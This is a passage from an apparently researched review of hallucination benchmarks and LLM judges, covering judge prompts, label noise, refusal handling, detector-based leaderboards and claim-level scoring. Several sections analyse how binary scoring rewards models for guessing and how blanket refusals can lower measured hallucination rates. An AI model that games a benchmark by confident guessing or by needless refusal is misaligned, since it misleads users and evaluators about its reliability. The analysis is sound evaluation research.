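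The smallest judges did not benefit as reliably. Llama 3 8B went from flagging too many answers to missing 117 of the 153 hallucinated ones, despite having passed all six simple test cases that Valjakka and colleagues used to check whether each judge could follow the correctness prompt.

### Isolating the rule and the extra detail

The two prompts differ in layout as well as rule, so the rule alone may not explain the rise in GPT-5.4's kappa from 0.021 to 0.619. As a control, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each rule and tested all four prompts with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers.

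| Prompt | Kappa | Share of sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 0.409 | 53.3% |
| Faithfulness, structured | 0.305 | 63.5% |
| Correctness, short | 0.714 | 12.0% |
| Correctness, structured | 0.739 | 11.2% |

Changing the rule made a large difference with either layout, but adding structure to the correctness prompt made little. With the short faithfulness prompt, a benchmark would report a hallucination rate of 73%, compared with 44% for the structured correctness prompt and 45% for the human annotator. The structured correctness prompt came close to the annotator's rate partly because the judge's 56 false alarms and 60 misses nearly cancel out.

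Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether extra detail causes the false alarms. They took 140 answers that two annotators had both labelled sound, and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answered the question, without adding or changing any words. After people had checked the results and removed two failed cases, the answers averaged 15.6 words, down from 48.4.

One question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer was "Melbourne". The original answer added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged this answer but accepted a shortened version without the extra detail. Across all 138 pairs, it flagged 52.9% of the original answers and 23.2% (32) of the shortened ones. Extra detail was therefore a major cause of the false alarms, but not the only one.

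### How close the judges come to people

The judges' remaining errors were mainly in long answers. A limit on output length had cut off 258 of the 900 answers, most of them to TruthfulQA questions. The table gives kappa with the main annotator, using the correctness prompt for the judges.

| Labeller | Complete answers | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
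| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On complete answers, the best judges agreed with the main annotator nearly as well as a second human annotator did. On answers that the limit had cut off, they agreed much less well than the second annotator. The comparison is rough because the second annotator labelled only 300 of the answers.

Valjakka and colleagues used one person's judgements as the truth for the whole test and did not settle that person's 29 disagreements with the second annotator. The study covers only English questions, answered by models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models make fewer simple mistakes and add more true detail, so the choice of rule could matter even more for them, but nobody has tested this with the same design.

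### When judges grade judges

Labels can contain random or systematic errors. Suppose half of the answers are hallucinated, and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. A detector with a true AUROC of A will then have a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(A − 0.5).

With 10% of labels wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74. Both scores are too low, but the better detector still ranks first.

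Systematic labelling errors can change how detectors rank. Suppose people find 30 hallucinated answers in a set of 100. An LLM judge labels the same 30 as hallucinated, but also 20 sound answers that contain true extra details. The table shows the F1 of two detectors on this set.

| Detector | F1 on people's labels | F1 on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the 30 hallucinated answers | 1.00 | 0.75 |
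| Flags the same 50 answers as the judge | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A detector gets a perfect score if it makes the same mistakes as the judge, and loses a quarter of its score if it makes none. This is a particular risk when the detector is also an LLM judge, because language models may interpret text in similar ways.

Valjakka and colleagues' results suggest that real judges do share some errors. Using correctness prompts, the four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average kappa of 0.78 with each other and about 0.71 with the human annotator. Comparing one model with itself under two prompts may have raised the first figure, but this can't account for the whole gap. A judge would therefore tend to look better when tested on another judge's labels than on human ones.

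Chen and colleagues, who built TRIVIA+, argue for this reason that people should verify the labels in a test set. They accept cheaper labels for training, where errors are harder to avoid, and released four sets of deliberately faulty training labels so that others can study the effect of such errors. In their experiments, errors that depended on an example's content significantly harmed detectors, but random errors did not.

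### What a benchmark should state and check

Valjakka and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state whether its labels measure faithfulness to the reference or factual correctness. If the goal is correctness, the judge's prompt should explicitly allow true additions. For summaries and RAG answers, faithfulness is often the right standard, and the same prompt would cause the judge to miss unsupported claims. Benchmarks should also state any similarity threshold and how they label refusals, which the two studies treat in opposite ways.

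They also recommend checking automatic labels against a small set of human ones before treating them as the truth. The human annotators must apply the benchmark's stated rule, since two annotators can agree perfectly while both measure the wrong thing. The check should report false alarms and misses as separate figures, separately for long and short answers, because a single kappa would hide the patterns that distort detectors' scores. With 300 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the two annotators' kappa of 0.81 ran from 0.73 to 0.88, so a much smaller sample could not reliably tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

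## Recognising, producing and declining: what a yes-or-no label leaves out

Li and colleagues' best-known HaluEval scores measure how well models recognise hallucinations. But someone choosing a chatbot usually wants to know how often its own answers will be wrong, which requires testing what it produces.

### HaluEval 2.0

Li and colleagues, who created HaluEval, carried out such a test in *The Dawn After the Dark*, which introduced HaluEval 2.0. The benchmark has 8,770 questions and no ready-made answers. 3,000 questions come from HotpotQA, and the rest cover biomedicine, finance, science and education. The team kept questions on which three ChatGPT answers differed, as it had for HaluEval's general queries.

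Each model answers the questions. GPT-4 then extracts the factual statements from each answer and marks them true, false or unknown, and only "false" counts as a hallucination. If answer i contains Sᵢ statements, of which Fᵢ are false, the two hallucination rates over n answers are

micro rate = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ/Sᵢ

macro rate = (number of answers with Fᵢ > 0)/n.

The macro rate counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any error, while the micro rate measures the average share of each answer that is false. The table compares both rates on the HotpotQA questions with accuracy on HaluEval's recognition test, which uses questions from the same dataset.

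| Model | Recognition accuracy | Answers with a false statement | False statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 69.8% | 39.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude | 67.6% | 55.4% | 19.5% |
| ChatGPT | 62.6% | 47.2% | 13.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60.3% | 66.8% | 29.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 44.5% | 25.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.7% | 70.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 81.0% | 32.6% |
| Alpaca 7B | 6.7% | 65.7% | 29.6% |

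Li and colleagues see an "implicit correlation" between recognising hallucinations and avoiding them. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between recognition accuracy and the share of answers free of false statements is 0.67. It falls to 0.50 without Claude 2, which refused most of the questions and so gave few answers that could be wrong. This is weak evidence from very few models, and there are large exceptions. Vicuna and text-davinci-002 were equally good at recognition, but Vicuna's answers contained false statements one and a half times as often. Alpaca had by far the worst recognition score, probably because it didn't reply in the required format, yet it produced fewer answers with false statements than Llama 2.

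The two hallucination rates can also rank models differently. Text-davinci-002 had fewer answers with false statements than Claude, but a larger share of its statements were false. Li and colleagues attribute such reversals to answer length. If errors were independent, these rates would imply about two statements per answer for text-davinci-002 and about four for Claude.

Li and colleagues selected questions likely to cause errors, so, as they acknowledge, none of these rates describes everyday use. The effect can be large. ChatGPT's macro rate on biomedical questions was 14.7% on the full set and 48.8% on a smaller set they chose using the same similarity scores, although a different prompt may explain part of the increase.

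GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human labellers 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when most statements are true. On the smaller set of science questions, GPT-4 marked only about 6% of the statements in an average ChatGPT answer as false, so a judge that called every statement true might have matched the labellers about as often.

### Queries from real users

In *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) tested models on 500 queries that people had sent to ChatGPT. They started with about 100,000 shared conversations and noticed that replies containing phrases such as "As an AI language model" often followed difficult queries. They trained a classifier to find similar queries, had GPT-4 sort these into five types, and checked the types by hand. They kept only queries on which Alpaca hallucinated, until they had 100 of each type.

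GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each query using web search results, and later judged other models' responses against it. The hallucination rate was 18.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, 35.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 61.6% for Vicuna 13B and 99.2% for Alpaca. Alpaca's rate is so high mainly because the selection removed the queries it had handled well.

Some of the types stretch the meaning of hallucination. One covers requests for inappropriate content, and includes Alpaca's response to "tell me a joke about women" as an example of a hallucination. Another covers requests involving images or sound, which the models of the time could not handle but many newer ones can.

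Three experts also judged 20 responses each from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The paper gives accuracy rates of 85% for GPT-4 as a judge and 70% for human judges, but its more detailed counts suggest that both percentages measure how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts, which was on 17 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 20 responses and 14 of GPT-4 Turbo's. Of the seven GPT-4 Turbo responses that either GPT-4 or the experts flagged, both flagged only one, for a kappa of 0.08. The sample is tiny, but it gives little reason to trust the 18.6% figure.

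The scoring also rewards refusals. A response counts as sound if it agrees with the reference answer or admits that the model can't fulfil the request. A program that answered all 500 queries with "I'm unable to help with that" would therefore have a hallucination rate close to zero.

### Two ways to handle refusals

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a faithfulness benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary. Judge models first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfil the request. They then accept a remaining response only if the document supports all of it, so each answer gets one label as a whole.

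The benchmark has 860 public and 859 private examples, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review. The first judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the final score combines their verdicts, which limits the influence of any one judge's bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version with the same prompts but newer judges. A model's score could therefore change between versions even if its responses stayed the same.

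HalluLens reports refusals separately from wrong answers. In its short-answer test, a language model generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, so developers can't train on the questions in advance. Bang and colleagues assume that the tested models saw Wikipedia in training and should be able to answer, so they count every refusal as a "false refusal". They report the share of questions a model declined, the share of its attempted answers that were wrong and the share of all questions it answered correctly. The fourth column below can be calculated from the first two figures.

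| Model | Declined | Wrong, out of attempted questions | Wrong, out of all questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 24.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 17.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest wrong answers overall, but only because it declined most of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B was the most reliable when it answered, while GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly. Which model hallucinates least therefore depends on the measure, and a benchmark that reported only one measure would hide the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and answering more questions.

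These results depend on automatic labels too. A Llama 3.1 70B judge identified refusals with 96.7% accuracy and wrong answers with 95.6%. In a sample of the generated reference answers, 97.2% were correct.

### Leaderboards that use a detector as the judge

Checking by hand how often models hallucinate takes a lot of work, so some leaderboards use a detector instead. The company Vectara has run one with its HHEM detector since 2023, as Tamber and colleagues describe. Each model summarises the same set of unpublished articles. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries counted this way.

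The current version of Vectara's leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3 and covers more than 100 models, according to dev.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a directory page that records an update in May 2026. The number of articles has grown from 1,000 to over 7,700. Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* says Vectara made this change because the leading models' scores were too close together. Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard because it advertises the company's detector.

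A detector's mistakes distort such rates in a predictable way. Let r be the true share of hallucinated summaries. The detector catches some of these, and their share of all summaries is r × recall. It also wrongly flags some of the sound summaries, which make up the remaining 1 − r. Adding the two gives

measured rate = r × recall + (1 − r) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose a detector has 75% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, 20 are hallucinated, and the detector catches 15 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones. The measured hallucination rate is therefore 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%, and about three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

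| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.4% |
| 4% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 33.0% |

A model with a true rate of 4% hallucinates twice as often as one with a true rate of 2%, but its measured rate is only about a fifth higher. With this detector, the leaderboard's rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that.

The formula can also be written as

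measured rate = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × r.

The detector therefore multiplies the true difference between models by its recall minus its false-alarm rate, here 0.70. This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. Tamber and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 67.7% on RAGTruth's summaries for HHEM-2.1-Open, an older public version, which gives a factor of only 0.35. A true difference of two percentage points would then appear as 0.7 points. HHEM-2.3 may be better, and its accuracy may differ on Vectara's own articles.

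If the detector's recall and false-alarm rate are the same for every model, the leaderboard still ranks the models correctly, apart from random error, but these rates may differ between models. Suppose the model with a true rate of 2% rewords its sources more freely, so the detector wrongly flags 7% of its sound summaries instead of 5%. Its measured rate rises to 8.4%, and it falls behind the model with a true rate of 4%.

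The larger set of articles reduces random error but not the detector's bias. With 1,000 articles, the standard error of the difference between 6.4% and 7.8% is about 1.1 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 7,700, the standard error is about 0.4 points.

In principle, one can solve the formula for r to correct the measured rate, but when hallucinations are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With recall at 75%, a measured rate of 6.4% implies a true rate of 4.7% if the false-alarm rate is 3%, 2.0% if it is 5%, and 0.6% if it is 6%. A useful correction would require a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate for each model, and therefore many human labels.

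### When guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards models for hallucinating. To illustrate hallucination, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

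p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The score for "I don't know" is 0. The expected score for a guess can't be negative, so it is never lower than that, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

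which is zero at p = t and positive above it. A model that wants a high score should then decline whenever its confidence is below the threshold. The table shows expected scores for answering, compared with 0 for declining.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | 20% confident | 60% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
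| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They therefore think new hallucination tests will achieve little while developers compete mainly on these established benchmarks, and want the established benchmarks to penalise wrong answers. They also want the instructions to state how confident a model should be before answering, because otherwise no single model can be best for every balance between answering and declining.

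The calculation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not whether such tests are the main reason that models keep hallucinating. The HalluLens results suggest that developers have considerable freedom over how often their models decline to answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the questions and Mistral Nemo, a model of similar size, only 1%, even though developers commonly report scores on the same kinds of benchmark.

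### What a 59% hallucination rate means

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out ones that had become too easy.

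The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% confident. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

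wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This formula measures how often a model gave a wrong answer on the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it leaves out correct answers. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

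These figures don't measure the share of answers that are false. For example, two imaginary models might each receive 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Declined | 4 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula | 60% | 10% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 6% | 13% |

Both models gave six false answers each. Model A has the far higher hallucination rate because it seldom declined the few questions it couldn't answer correctly. But when Model A does give an answer, it is more likely to be correct.

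A similar calculation is possible for two real models, using their hallucination rates and published net scores (48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon). If partial answers count as declined, the results are roughly as follows.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 59% |
| Wrong | 17% | 5% |
| Declined or partial | 17% | 37% |
| Published hallucination rate | 50% | 11% |
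| Share of given answers that are wrong | 21% | 7% |

Here, the model with the higher hallucination rate is also less reliable when it answers, although it answers more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 reached 68%, so Astra presumably did at least as well. If so, Astra failed to give a correct answer to at most 32% of the questions. At most 59% of those failures were wrong answers, which is at most about 19% of all questions.

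Each model's rate also comes from a different set of questions, since a more knowledgeable model fails on fewer and probably harder ones. The rate is still a useful measure of whether a model declines when it should, and models can improve on it without learning more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

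OpenAI reported a far lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the company first gave the rate as 4.2% in its launch post and changed it to 2% later that day. The 2% and 51% figures come from different tests, and the AA-Omniscience formula excludes every question that the model answered correctly, so the gap doesn't mean that either figure is false.

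### A wrong date and an invented court case

A yes-or-no label also ignores how much of an answer is wrong and how serious the errors are. Suppose two answers to a legal question each make ten claims. The first has one error, the date of a judgment. The second has three, because it gives the name, court and ruling of a case that does not exist. The any-error rule labels both answers as hallucinated.

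*FActScore* (2023) proposes scoring each claim separately. The method has two steps:

1. Split the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check whether a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports each one.

If A is the set of atomic facts in an answer, the answer's score is

(number of facts in A that the source supports) / |A|.

A model's score is the average over all the questions it responds to. In the legal example, the first answer scores 9/10 and the second 7/10, which shows that the second contains more false information. RAGTruth's span labels mark which parts of an answer are wrong.

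The repair is only partial because every fact has the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists explicitly. If the second answer had mentioned the invented case in only one of its ten claims, both answers would have scored 9/10. Yet a lawyer who relied on the invented case would probably face much worse consequences than one who got a date wrong.

The score also ignores what an answer leaves out. A model can get a perfect score by stating one safe fact, or raise its average by declining difficult questions. To address the first problem, HalluLens also measures recall in its test of long answers, dividing the number of supported claims by 32. An answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, has an F1 of 0.83.

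*FActScore* describes human checking of every claim as time-consuming and costly, and proposes an automatic version for that reason. Automatic checking still takes a lot of computation. HalluLens retrieves passages for each claim and has a model with 405 billion parameters compare the claim with them. If answers to its 250 prompts averaged 32 claims, testing one model would require 8,000 comparisons.

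HaluEval 2.0 has GPT-4 judge all the statements from an answer together. Li and colleagues did this to save effort and because some statements provide the background for others, so a statement can be misleading or impossible to judge on its own.

A single label is useful because people often have to accept or reject an answer as a whole. A program that decides whether to show an answer to a customer has to show all of it or none, unless it can identify and remove the false claims. If one claim in ten is false and a reader doesn't know which, they can't safely use the other nine. Claim-by-claim scores are more useful to someone who will correct the answer, or to a developer who wants to know whether a model is improving.

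A benchmark can also account for severity while keeping a single verdict. Harvey LAB-AA, which tests AI agents on 120 legal tasks, checks each piece of work against the documents for the task. According to Artificial Analysis, work that contains a "material" hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. An invented precedent would presumably count as material, while a trivial slip in a date might not. But people may disagree more often about which errors are material than about whether a claim is true.
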